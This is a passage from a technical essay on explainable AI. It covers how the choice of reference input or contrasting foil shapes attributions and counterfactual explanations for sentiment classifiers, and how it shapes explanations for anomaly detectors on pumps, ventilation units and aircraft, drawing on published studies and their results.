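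The language model's suggested words act as a reference distribution, and its training data determines how much weight each word gets. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) makes those weights easier to inspect by taking word probabilities from a collection of texts in the same field instead of from a text generator. The words suggested to go with "from start to finish" might then be mostly praise in one collection and mostly complaints in another.

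### When blanks favour one label

A stand-in can also push every prediction in the same direction. Suppose that each mask lowers the log odds of "positive" by 0.5, whichever word it replaces, and that "gripping" is the only word that matters, with an effect of +3. Masking the words one at a time gives +3.5 for "gripping" and +0.5 for each of the other four, so the explanation shows even "from" and "to" as mildly positive.

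Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a study of image classifiers. When they blacked out parts of photographs, a standard network's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", whatever the photograph showed. LIME's explanations of that network did no better than random ones when tested by removing the highest-ranked regions. A transformer, which splits its input into tokens as BERT does, avoided most of the problem when they dropped the tokens for the missing regions. They remark that words are easy to remove from sentences, but RoBERTa's loss of accuracy under deletion suggests that dropping tokens is more harmful in text than in images.

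Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to correct the bias without retraining the model. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each label before and after random features go missing:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that receive label $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of incomplete inputs that receive it. If a sentiment model labels 50% of complete reviews negative but 80% of incomplete ones, the bias is 0.19.

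MCal adds a small linear formula after the model's outputs, fitted so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches the original prediction for the complete one. Its developers recommend a separate formula for each share of missing features, because the bias usually varies with that share. On a set of chest X-rays, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while retraining the whole model reduced it to 0.027. On a table of breast cancer data, the model's built-in way of handling missing values raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213, while MCal nearly eliminated it.

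The text experiments used medical exam questions rather than reviews, and they replaced missing words in the input to Llama-3.1-8B with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". On one of the two question sets, using a separate formula for each share of missing words reduced the bias more than a single formula did, without harming accuracy. The evidence that explanations of text improve is much weaker, because the systematic test of explanations used brain scans. For text, there are only selected examples from another model, in which relevant symptoms such as "hematuria" gained importance.

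For a sentiment model with one log-odds score, a single formula could only shift and stretch the scale. It would change every word's Shapley value in log odds by the same factor, so "from" would still have a share it shouldn't have. Separate formulas for each number of missing words could do better, because they could add back 0.5 for each mask in the example. But they can't correct the model's reaction to one particular odd sentence, since they use only the output score and the number of missing words.

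### References inside the model

Another approach leaves the words of the review in place and makes the comparison inside the network. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compare a text's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, with those of real reference texts. The method works like this:

1. Choose training texts to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for the label in question, and store the activations of 30 such texts. For a positive review, these are texts that the model is almost certain are negative.
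2. Calculate a set of attributions from each reference text.
3. Test each set by deleting its top-ranked words one by one. Keep it only if the average fall in the model's probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all the sets.
4. Average the sets that remain.

In the second step, token $i$ receives

$$I_i = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_i^{\ell}\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A_i^{\ell}} \cdot \bigl(A_i^{\ell} - R_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

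where $A_i^{\ell}$ is the token's activation in layer $\ell$, $R_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at the same position in the reference text, and $\alpha_i^{\ell}$ is how much attention the layer pays to the token. The fraction is the slope of the output with respect to the activation.

Han and colleagues tested this with BERT on four collections of reviews. For two of them, the table summarizes how far the model's confidence fell when the researchers removed the top-ranked words. Higher scores are better. The last row shows AttCAT, an earlier method that uses activations without a reference.

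| Reference texts | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently given the other label | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| Random | 0.433 | 0.634 |
| Same label as the review | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| None (AttCAT) | 0.461 | 0.644 |

Random references did slightly worse than none, so the gain comes from matching the references to the foil. The size of the gain is less certain, because the third step selects attributions that do well when words are deleted, and the final test also removes words.

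The comparison is also hard to interpret. It sets the activation for "gripping" against the activation for whatever word comes first in a negative review. This is less arbitrary than comparing the words themselves, because activations in later layers reflect the whole text, but the two positions still correspond only by accident. The attributions also don't satisfy completeness, because the formula uses the slope only at the review itself and weights it by attention.

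### Named replacements for prompted models

Many generative models have no mask token because they are trained to write text one token at a time, not to fill in blanks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that zeros and padding don't represent missing information for such models either. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless puts a mask token into the prompts of large language models and states that this avoids out-of-distribution effects. That claim seems doubtful for any model trained without the token.

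Captum, an open-source explanation library from Meta, lets users specify the replacement. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe templates with a slot for each feature and a specified alternative for each slot. In their example, "Dave" becomes "Sarah" and "Palm Coast" becomes "Seattle". A slot can also draw alternatives from a distribution, such as common first names. They advise choosing alternatives that keep the text natural and changing related slots together, because a city paired with the wrong state would be another odd input.

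For the short review, the two slots could be "gripping", with "dull" as the alternative, and "from start to finish", with "in places". All four combinations are things that people write. Suppose a model gives them these scores in log odds:

| | "from start to finish" | "in places" |
|---|---|---|
| "Gripping" | +3 | +1 |
| "Dull" | −3 | −1 |

With "Dull in places" as the reference, the difference to divide is 4. "Gripping" adds 2 if it goes in first and 6 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is +4. The phrase "from start to finish" adds 2 after "gripping" but subtracts 2 after "dull", so its value is 0. That is a sensible result when the question is why the review is positive rather than negative, because the phrase strengthens whichever opinion it follows.

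Slots can hold more than single words. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to judge the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" after four labelled examples, and treated each example as a feature. The reference was the same prompt without examples. All four examples had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive", and the largest in magnitude, −0.275, belonged to an enthusiastic review labelled positive. These values mean that the examples made the model less confident in "Positive" than it was without them, not that the model read praise as criticism.

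Captum's users have to choose the replacement words themselves, and Miglani and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work. Their choice changes the question. A user who replaced "gripping" with "watchable" instead of "dull" would be asking why the review is so enthusiastic.

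## What should a positive review be contrasted with?

Choosing between "dull" and "watchable" as a replacement for "gripping" requires a foil. A positive review has several plausible foils: the opposite label, a neutral label, a neighbouring star rating, or the same verdict at lower strength. Suppose a model predicts four stars out of five for the invented review "Thin plot, but superb acting", where one or two stars count as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive.

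| Foil | An edit that might produce it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | "Thin plot and dreadful acting" | The acting is good rather than bad |
| Neutral | "Thin plot, but passable acting" | The acting is better than passable |
| Five stars | "Clever plot and superb acting" | The plot is thin |
| Four stars, but only just | "Thin plot, but good acting" | "Superb" is stronger than "good" |

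In three of the rows, "thin plot" appears in both versions, so it is not part of the explanation. When the foil is a five-star review, "thin plot" is the whole explanation and the superb acting is left out. A film-maker who wants to know why the film lost a star needs that row, because contrasting the review with a negative one won't show this.

Lipton requires fact and foil to have largely similar histories. This favours nearby foils, because a four-star review has more in common with a five-star review than with a one-star review. But the nearest foil isn't always useful. A developer who wants to know whether the model can tell praise from abuse should use the opposite label.

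Researchers mostly use the opposite label, which leaves neutral texts without a foil. For example, *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) tests models on political posts rewritten to reverse their sentiment, but does not rewrite neutral ones. It still makes sense to ask why a mixed review was labeled neutral. The answer would cite the review's complaints if the foil is "positive" and its praise if the foil is "negative".

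### How MiCE edits a review

Even with "negative" as the foil, the explanation needs a negative text to compare the review with. One way to get this text is to edit the review until the model's label changes, which produces a counterfactual. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, illustrate this with a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", and replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit shows which word separated the original answer from that foil.

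Their method, MiCE, uses a second network as an editor. They built the editor from T5, a Google language model that can fill gaps in text. The process has three steps:

1. Train the editor. MiCE takes reviews from the classifier's training data and masks between 20% and 55% of the words, choosing those with the largest gradients, to which the classifier's score is most sensitive. It puts the review's label in front, and the editor learns to restore the missing words. The editor thereby learns which words go with each label in a given context.
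2. Choose words to mask. For a new positive review, MiCE ranks the words by gradient again, masks the highest-ranked ones and puts "negative" in front. The editor then writes 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. Search for a small edit. MiCE varies the share of masked words, up to 55%, looking for the smallest share that still flips the label. It keeps the three most promising versions and edits them again if necessary, for up to three rounds.

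The user can choose any foil. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues used the classifier's second-ranked label, which is the other label when there are only two.

In a test on 5,000 IMDB film reviews, with a classifier that was right 95.9% of the time, MiCE flipped the label of every review. It changed 17.3% of the words on average (about 35 in a 200-word review) when the editor learned from the classifier's own labels, and 18.5% when it learned from the true ones. The edited reviews were about as predictable to another language model as the originals, which suggests that they read naturally.

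We learn little about MiCE from the flip rate alone, because an editor that skipped the first step, training, still flipped 99.5% of the reviews. But that editor had to change 36.0% of the words. The training mainly makes the edits smaller.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't guarantee the smallest edit. Part of an edit might have been enough to flip the label, which would make some of the changed words irrelevant. Searching harder for a smaller edit would add to the roughly 15 seconds that a single edit already took, and *CREST* (2023) reports that optimising directly for closeness can make counterfactuals less fluent, less varied and less likely to have the intended label.

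### Steering the edits

Unlike MiCE, which uses the classifier throughout the search, Polyjuice (Wu et al., 2021) uses it only at the end. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Polyjuice as a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on existing datasets of counterfactual texts. Polyjuice generates altered versions of a sentence, and the classifier scores them. The versions that change the classifier's output most serve as the explanation.

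The user controls the kind of edit instead of the foil. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight kinds, including negating a statement, changing a quantifier, and inserting, deleting or shuffling phrases. The user can also mark the place to edit with a blank, though *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that some results contained leftover markers.

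Polyjuice writes its edits without using the classifier, so it can reveal a quirk of the classifier only if an edit happens to trigger that quirk. The survey questions whether filtering ties the explanation closely enough to the model.

CAT uses topics to guide its edits. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021) use the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which their classifier labels as science and technology. Replacing either "technologies" with "jobs" or "time" with "investment" changes the label to business. They find the first edit more informative because the second keeps "technologies" and barely changes what the headline is about.

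To favour edits of the first kind, they trained classifiers for 42 topics, such as medicine, politics and hockey. CAT ranks the words of a text by attribution, masks the important ones or inserts masks beside them, and lets BERT suggest words for the gaps. It then looks for the edited text $x'$ with the highest value of

$$\max_j |\Delta_j| - \beta m + \lambda \max_{c \neq y}\bigl[f_c(x') - f_y(x)\bigr] + \eta\, p(x') - \nu\, d(x, x')$$

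Here $\Delta_j$ is the change in the score for topic $j$, and $m$ is the number of topics whose scores change by more than a threshold. The first two terms therefore favour a large shift in a few topics. In the third term, $y$ is the original label and $f_c(x')$ is the score of the edited text for another label $c$. The last two terms reward natural language, measured by $p$, and penalise the number of changed words, $d$. The other Greek letters are weights that the developers must set.

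The third term also sets the foil to whichever other label scores highest. A user who wanted to know why a headline was not about sport might get an explanation of why it was not about business.

On Yelp reviews of businesses, CAT flipped every label and changed 11% of the words, while MiCE flipped 99% and changed 35%. Chemmengath and colleagues also ran two user studies, with 37 and 38 participants from data science, engineering and business analytics. The participants saw an edited news headline and guessed how the classifier had labelled the original. They guessed better with CAT than with MiCE or an earlier method, GYC, though the gap with MiCE was much smaller. They also rated CAT's explanations easier to understand than those from a version without the list of topics.

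These studies don't show that CAT helps people understand sentiment models. The headlines had four possible labels, so knowing the foil still left three possibilities. With only two labels, anyone who knows the foil can work out the original label without reading either text.

### Many edits flip the same label

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits of 76 film reviews with people's edits of the same reviews. Both changed a similar share of the words (17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for people), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. One reason is that the people were trying to reverse the review's meaning, while MiCE only had to reverse the classifier's output.

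Ross and colleagues describe a review that praises a wartime film for its characters, acting and humour, and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" but left all the praise in place, and the classifier's label became negative. The researchers then looked at 902 reviews with very small edits. When the foil was negative, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would predict. When the foil was positive, it removed "4/10".

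This is a good explanation of the classifier, which evidently gives the rating more weight than everything else in that review. Most readers would still call the edited version positive, so it is a poor explanation of why the review is positive. The edit shows only that the praise was not enough to outweigh a low rating, so the classifier may still have taken the praise into account.

A small edit can also change what a review is about. In the invented review "A warm, funny film from Denmark", replacing "film" with "beer" could make the review negative, because "warm" and "funny" are usually faults in a beer. This changes one word, whereas "A cold, dull film from Denmark" changes two, so a search for the fewest changes would choose the beer version. The resulting explanation, that the review is positive because it is about a film, might be true of the model but would puzzle anyone who had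 asked about the reviewer's opinion.

CAT's formula could make this worse because it rewards a shift of topic. That makes sense when the labels are themselves topics, as in news, but for a review it would probably favour the beer over the dull film. Chemmengath and colleagues also used the news topics for their Yelp reviews, so the small size of CAT's edits there doesn't rule out such changes.

El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, question whether the edited reviews of MiCE and Polyjuice are realistic alternatives to the originals. They trained both methods on film reviews and applied them to 977 restaurant reviews. In one test, they checked whether each edited review was *connected* to its original, meaning that a chain of neighbouring texts with the same label leads from one to the other. They measured how close two texts are by comparing the lists of numbers that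 represent them in a language model such as GPT-2. Under the strictest setting, only about half of the edits from either method were connected. More edits passed under looser settings, especially those from Polyjuice.

The definition is hard to apply to counterfactuals. It requires both ends of the chain to have the same label, but a successful edit has a different label from its original, so no successful edit could meet the definition if it were read literally. The test makes more sense as a check on whether an edited review belongs among real reviews with its new label. The move from films to restaurants may also have lowered the scores. Another result is easier to interpret. When they reworded the original reviews without changing the meaning, MiCE's edits became less typical of real reviews, but Polyjuice's did not. A user could therefore get a different reference text from MiCE just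 because the reviewer had phrased the same opinion differently.

### Counterfactuals from large language models

A large language model can write a counterfactual without a specially trained editor. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives its GPT-4o prompt, which asks for the minimal change that flips the sentiment and includes the example of changing "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". Even this example involves choosing how negative the contrast should be, since "hate" would be closer to the opposite of "love".

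A language model's first edit often fails to change a classifier's label. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, asked three language models to edit film reviews so that a BERT classifier would change its label. With one simple prompt, the smallest model succeeded for 58.5% of the reviews, the middle one for 68.4% and the largest for 92.4%. Letting the models try again after each failure, with feedback such as the classifier's confidence or the words with the highest attributions, raised all three success rates to between 96% and 100%. The edited reviews scored between 0.80 and 0.90 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

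A model can also write counterfactuals for its own labels. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families label a film review, edit it to get the opposite label, and then label the edited version. The table shows the results with the basic prompt for the smallest and largest model in each family.

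| Model | Labels flipped | Text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 22.0% |

The smallest Llama model rewrote half of the review, but this almost never changed how it classified the review. Depending on the prompt, 44% to 61% of the largest models' edits fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the review's sentiment.

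Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words responsible for its verdict and then change only some of them. The edits were usually smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they didn't consistently flip the label more often. The success rate rose to 89.4% for the largest Llama model and fell to 82.9% for the largest Qwen model. An explanation can therefore seem more sensible to people without being a better guide to what the model does.

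The example in their prompts also shows how loosely "minimal" can apply to text. It turns a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging into one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Because every opinion has changed, a reader can't tell which of the three complaints mattered.

Nobody can list every possible review to find the smallest edit that changes a model's prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using tables with two to four features, such as a person's age and education. They recorded a model's prediction for every combination of values, so they knew exactly which change was smallest. When they asked OpenAI's o3 for counterfactuals, its answers always changed its prediction, but the changes were much larger than necessary. For example, when asked to turn a cheaper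 house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. On the income data, the average success rate of the seven models fell from 97% to 36%, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Those models are several generations old, and results for tables may not carry over to reviews, where replacing one adjective can reverse the meaning. The results are still a reason to feed every counterfactual back into the model, as Kalyvas and colleagues did, and not to rely on a model's own description of its edit as minimal.

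An edit can flip the model's label without changing the sentiment, as the "4/10" review showed. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues asked 90 people to label texts that five language models had edited to reverse the label. For sentences from film reviews, people saw a reversal in only 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Automatic judges usually found a higher share. In the most extreme case, people saw a reversal in 42% of the edits by a Llama model, while the same model, acting as judge, classified about 86% as reversed.

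Whether an edit to a review needs to change its meaning or the model's output depends on the purpose. Someone who wants new training examples needs the meaning to change, while someone explaining a model needs the output to change. If only the output changes, the edit has probably exposed a weakness in the model. A developer would want to know about it, but a hotel manager reading a bad review would not learn much from it.

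### Comparing labels without rewriting the review

All of these methods explain a label by producing another text. The method of Jacovi and colleagues, which distinguished a dentist from an accountant and from a surgeon, instead keeps the text and changes only its representation. If $h$ is the representation in the last layer, and $w_{\text{fact}}$ and $w_{\text{foil}}$ are the weights for the two labels, the method replaces $h$ with

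$$h' = \frac{u^\top h}{u^\top u}\,u, \qquad u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$$

The product $u^\top h$ is the model's score for the fact minus its score for the foil, and it has the same value for $h'$ as for $h$.

This makes it possible to ask which foil a feature counts against. Jacovi and colleagues erased information about gender from the representations of short biographies. They then measured how much this changed the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. The largest effect, 0.804, was for "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the data, 9% of paralegals were men, compared with 62% of attorneys. The next largest effect, 0.225, was for "professor" rather than "teacher". The classifier used gender mainly to separate occupations with similar descriptions but different proportions of men and women.

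For a model that predicts star ratings, the same method could separate "four stars rather than five" from "four stars rather than one" without anyone writing a five-star or one-star review. But the erasure removes only information that a linear formula can detect in the last layer, so even if erasing a feature changes nothing, the model may have used it in an earlier layer. The method also doesn't show what a different text would have looked like. Scoring individual words still requires masks, so the method still needs a reference input, even though it doesn't need a contrasting review.

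### What two labels can and cannot show

With only two labels, isolating the difference between them changes nothing. The probability of "positive" is then

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u^\top h}}$$

This depends only on $u^\top h$, which the projection does not change. A two-label classifier's probability is already a contrast between its labels, whether or not the person explaining it mentions a foil.

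*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary attributions, which explain the score for the predicted label, with contrastive attributions, which explain that score minus the foil's score. For sentences from film reviews, the two kinds of explanation selected almost exactly the same words, with an agreement score of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement.

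The likely reason is that the two scores mirror each other. If the score for "negative" is always minus the score for "positive", subtracting it from the "positive" score doubles every attribution and leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. A word that raised both scores equally could make the two kinds of explanation differ, but it would not change the probability, so training does little to encourage this effect.

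Eberle and colleagues also used DynaSent, a collection of sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative, and again found almost no difference. But this was another two-label test, because the human annotations they used left out the neutral sentences, on the grounds that such sentences contain no evidence of sentiment.

They then turned to biographies of people in five medical occupations, where the choice of foil could make a difference. The correlation between ordinary and contrastive attributions remained high for RoBERTa, at 0.88 to 0.93 depending on model size, but was 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. For RoBERTa, the two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer.

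People also highlighted the words that explained the occupation in 100 of these biographies. Some people answered a plain question, such as why the person is a surgeon, and others answered a contrastive one, such as why the person is a surgeon rather than a physician. People agreed across the two groups about as much as they did within each group. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain things contrastively.

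That conclusion seems too strong. People marked four words on average for the contrastive question, compared with eight for the plain question. In one biography of a surgeon, people marked "medical degree" only for the plain question. Physicians have medical degrees too, so the theory of contrastive explanation predicts that people would leave those words out. The experiment does show that the most important words often stay the same when someone names a foil, particularly words as distinctive as "surgery".

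Experiments with two-label sentiment can show which words separate positive from negative and whether an edit flips the label, but not whether a method responds correctly to a change of foil, because each label has only one possible foil. A better test would use star ratings and reviews that mix praise and complaints. If "Thin plot, but superb acting" got four stars, the method should highlight "superb" when asked why it didn't get one star, and "thin" when asked why it didn't get five.

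## Which normal case should an anomaly be compared with?

A pump's archive may hold months of normal readings, any of which could serve as the reference for an anomaly. But these readings can differ from each other as much as they differ from the anomaly.

Take an invented pump that either idles or runs at full load. One sensor measures its power use and another the flow of water, both on a scale from 0 (idling) to 1 (full load). Power and flow normally rise and fall together, so the detector's anomaly score is (power − flow)². One morning the pump draws full power but moves no more water than when it idles, which gives a score of 1. The Shapley values depend on the reference:

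| Reference | Power | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| An idle reading (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| A full-load reading (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| The average, if the pump idles half the time (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random normal readings, if the pump idles 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The pump draws too much power for idling and moves too little water for full load. The first comparison might lead a mechanic to check the motor, and the second might lead them to look for a blocked filter. Both comparisons are correct, but which one helps depends on whether someone had set the pump to idle, and the detector has no record of that.

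Comparing the anomaly with the average or with random readings obscures this choice. The simple detector here classifies the half-load average as normal, but a detector that had learned the two modes would probably flag it as another anomaly, leaving little difference to explain. Random readings produce a mix of the two diagnoses, weighted by how often the pump idles.

### What each comparison can diagnose

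The question "why is the pump anomalous rather than normal?" is a P-contrast, so it doesn't specify a second case to compare the pump with. The question becomes an O-contrast if the pump is compared with another machine, or a T-contrast if it is compared with its own past.

| Reference | Contrast | What it can help to find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normal reading | P | A sensor far outside its usual range | The average state may never occur |
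| Random normal readings | P | How the reading differs from operation as a whole | It mixes modes |
| Nearest normal reading | P | The few sensors that set this reading apart | It may come from the wrong mode |
| Similar machine at the same time | O | A fault in this machine rather than a shared cause | The machines may differ in age or workload |
| Same machine earlier | T | What changed, and when | The weather or workload may have changed too |

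Suppose the central boiler in an office building fails, and the heating unit in every room opens its hot-water valve fully to compensate. Comparing one unit with itself an hour earlier suggests that its valve is at fault, though the valve is working properly. Comparing it with the unit next door shows no difference, which strongly suggests that the cause lies elsewhere in the building. If the valve in one unit had jammed open, both comparisons would point to it. A technician therefore learns more from both comparisons than from either alone.

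### Choosing the nearest clearly normal reading

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, give a complete procedure for picking a real reference. They wrote it for technicians who look after large fleets of devices. Their detector scores each reading from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal), and the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the training readings that the detector scores as clearly normal, for example at 0.9 or above.
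2. Sort these readings into clusters, so that each cluster represents a normal mode, and draw up to a fixed number of readings at random from each.
3. For each anomaly, choose the nearest of the readings drawn.
4. Apply integrated gradients, with that reading as the reference.

The first step ensures that the score rises from near 0 at the anomaly to near 1 at the reference, which leaves a difference of almost 1 for the explanation to divide. Without this filter, the nearest reading might be a borderline case that the detector also scores as suspicious.

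Clustering helps keep rare modes in the sample. If a device spends 95% of its time heating and 5% cooling, a small random sample may contain hardly any cooling readings. Sipple and Youssef plotted readings from 36 ventilation units and found that the clustered sample covered the clearly normal region much better than a plain random sample more than twice its size.

They choose the nearest reading because it gives the simplest explanation, and they cite psychological research in which people classify a new object by comparing it with similar ones they remember. However, which reading is nearest depends on how the features are scaled. The procedure rescales every feature and gives equal distances equal weight, so an unusual room temperature counts as much as an equally unusual airflow, even if only one of them matters to the technician. Lenders face the same problem when they weigh years in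 a job against income.

### Two modes at the same distance

Sipple and Youssef themselves illustrate the main difficulty with an anomaly that lies at the same distance from normal points in two modes. The detector gives all the normal points a score of 1. Comparing the anomaly with the point in one mode puts all the blame on the second feature, while comparing it with the point in the other mode puts all the blame on the first. Sipple and Youssef call both explanations valid.

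They also prove that if two reference points in the same mode are equally far from the anomaly and have the same score, the difference between their attributions shrinks to zero as the points move closer together. This justifies using a small sample from each mode instead of every normal reading. But the theorem doesn't help with choosing between modes, and it doesn't specify how close the points must be for their attributions to be similar.

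The theorem also assumes that the detector's slopes change smoothly. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features and the anomaly is at (0, 0). The references (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) are almost identical, have the same score and are equally far from the anomaly. Yet integrated gradients attribute the entire difference in score to the first feature with the first reference and to the second feature with the second. Many neural networks have similar abrupt changes in slope, but a path would have to run very close to one to produce this effect.

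An exact tie between modes must be rare, but a near tie causes the same problem. A little sensor noise could change which mode is nearest, and the explanation for the pump would switch from power to flow within a minute. It would be safer to show both comparisons when the distances are similar, or to use the control log to pick the mode.

Some methods average over modes instead. One is COIN, which Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) describe in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*. It collects normal cases near the anomaly, sorts them into clusters and finds the features that separate the anomaly from each cluster, then averages the results, giving larger clusters more weight. A mechanic would find the separate results for each cluster more useful than the average, for the same reason that Merrick and Taly grouped their comparisons for the bicycle model.

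### The ventilation and aircraft tests

Sipple and Youssef tested their procedure on two real faults. In an office ventilation unit, the temperature sensor failed intermittently, which led to too much airflow, a hot-water valve near 100% open and a cold room. In a small aircraft, the fuel pump partly failed in flight, and fuel pressure rose from its normal range of 50–80 psi to 80–120 psi. The table shows the average error of each explanation method:

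| Fault | Anomalous readings | Features | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation unit | 406 | 12 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Aircraft engine | 448 | 16 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

These errors look small partly because of how the researchers calculated them. Technicians marked the features relevant to each fault, and the ideal explanation divides a total blame of 1 equally among those features. The error is the average difference between this ideal and the actual explanation across all features, including the many that should get no blame. An explanation that assigned zero blame to every feature would have an error of only 8.3% on the ventilation data and 6.3% on the aircraft data, and SHAP and LIME had larger errors on both.

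Integrated gradients did better, but its error of 7.5% per feature adds up to 90% over 12 features. If the blame sums to 100%, this total counts misplaced blame twice, once for the feature that should have received it and once for the feature that did. About 45% of the blame was therefore misplaced for the ventilation data, and about 48% for the aircraft data. These figures may overstate the error, because the technicians could not say how important each marked feature was. If they marked three features and an explanation put all its blame on one of them, two thirds of that blame would count as misplaced.

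The tests don't show how much the nearest normal reading contributed to the result, because only integrated gradients used it and the three methods also differ in how they divide the blame. Isolating its effect would require running integrated gradients with the nearest reading and again with the average or a random one. The 854 readings also come from only two faults, so they amount to far fewer than 854 independent tests.

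The two tests also used different kinds of normal case. The ventilation detector learned from 203 similar units, so its references could come from other machines, while the aircraft detector learned from earlier flights of the same aircraft. Because the tests also involved different faults, the results can't show which kind of reference is better.

In another check, technicians recorded which part they had replaced or adjusted in each of 53 faulty ventilation units. In 51 cases, the explanation included at least one feature connected with that part. This standard is lenient, but it concerns what a technician needs. In the other two cases, the repair came long after the fault had begun.

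Such delays matter because the machine's own reactions can later hide the cause, so Sipple and Youssef advise technicians to look at the earliest anomalous readings. In another example, the hot water supplied to one unit cooled at 11:40. At 11:54, about 74% of the blame fell on the heating valve, which was fully open against a reference value of 50%. By 12:24, the unit had also increased its airflow to 1.2 cubic feet per minute, against a reference value of 0.5, and the valve and the airflow shared most of the blame.

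### Changing only the reference

Two other groups kept the attribution method fixed and changed the reference. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, took normal records from six data sets, altered one feature in each record and checked how highly KernelSHAP ranked that feature. A score of 1 means the altered feature always came first, and always coming second would give 0.5. They used four detectors on each data set, for 24 combinations.

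The median score was about 0.35 with eight cluster centres from the training data as references, and about 0.72 with the anomaly's eight nearest neighbours from the same data. This is much better evidence for nearby references than a comparison between SHAP and integrated gradients is.

But the advantage largely disappeared with real anomalies. Nobody knew for certain which features caused them, so Takeishi and Kawahara treated the feature that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups as the correct answer. The nearest neighbours did better than the cluster centres in 7 of 16 combinations and worse in 8. The artificial anomalies may have favoured the neighbours because a normal record with one altered feature still closely resembles other normal records, whereas a real fault can disturb many features at once.

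Tritscher and colleagues made a similar comparison, using SHAP with four references. Their fraud data came from a simulated production company, with 86 fraudulent records in which auditors had identified the suspicious entries. They also used 57 photographs of damaged wire mesh. The table shows how well the explanations ranked the truly anomalous features, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Reference | Fraud records | Wire mesh |
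|---|---|---|
| Average of the training data | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| Zeros | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| Nearest normal case | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's adapted values | 88.6 | 57.7 |

The nearest normal case came last on the fraud data, barely ahead of the 52.3 scored by random numbers multiplied by the record's own values. This may be because the search for the nearest case includes the suspicious entries, so it favours normal records that share them, and a feature with the same value in both records gets no blame. The same effect may explain why the nearest neighbours did so badly on one of Takeishi and Kawahara's data sets, where all 59 features were yes-or-no values and an altered feature could easily have the same value in the neighbouring records.

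One can avoid this by leaving the suspicious features out of the search. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* does so by matching only the sensors that still look normal. That would not help with the pump, because power and flow are each normal and only their combination is odd.

A real reference also doesn't guarantee realistic mixed inputs. Tritscher and colleagues took a photo of a bent wire mesh and replaced the bent part with the same area from the most similar photo of an undamaged mesh. The wires no longer lined up at the edges, so the patched picture contained a new anomaly. SHAP runs the detector on many such mixtures, and the detector may react to the joins instead of the damage.

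### Similar cases in recent work

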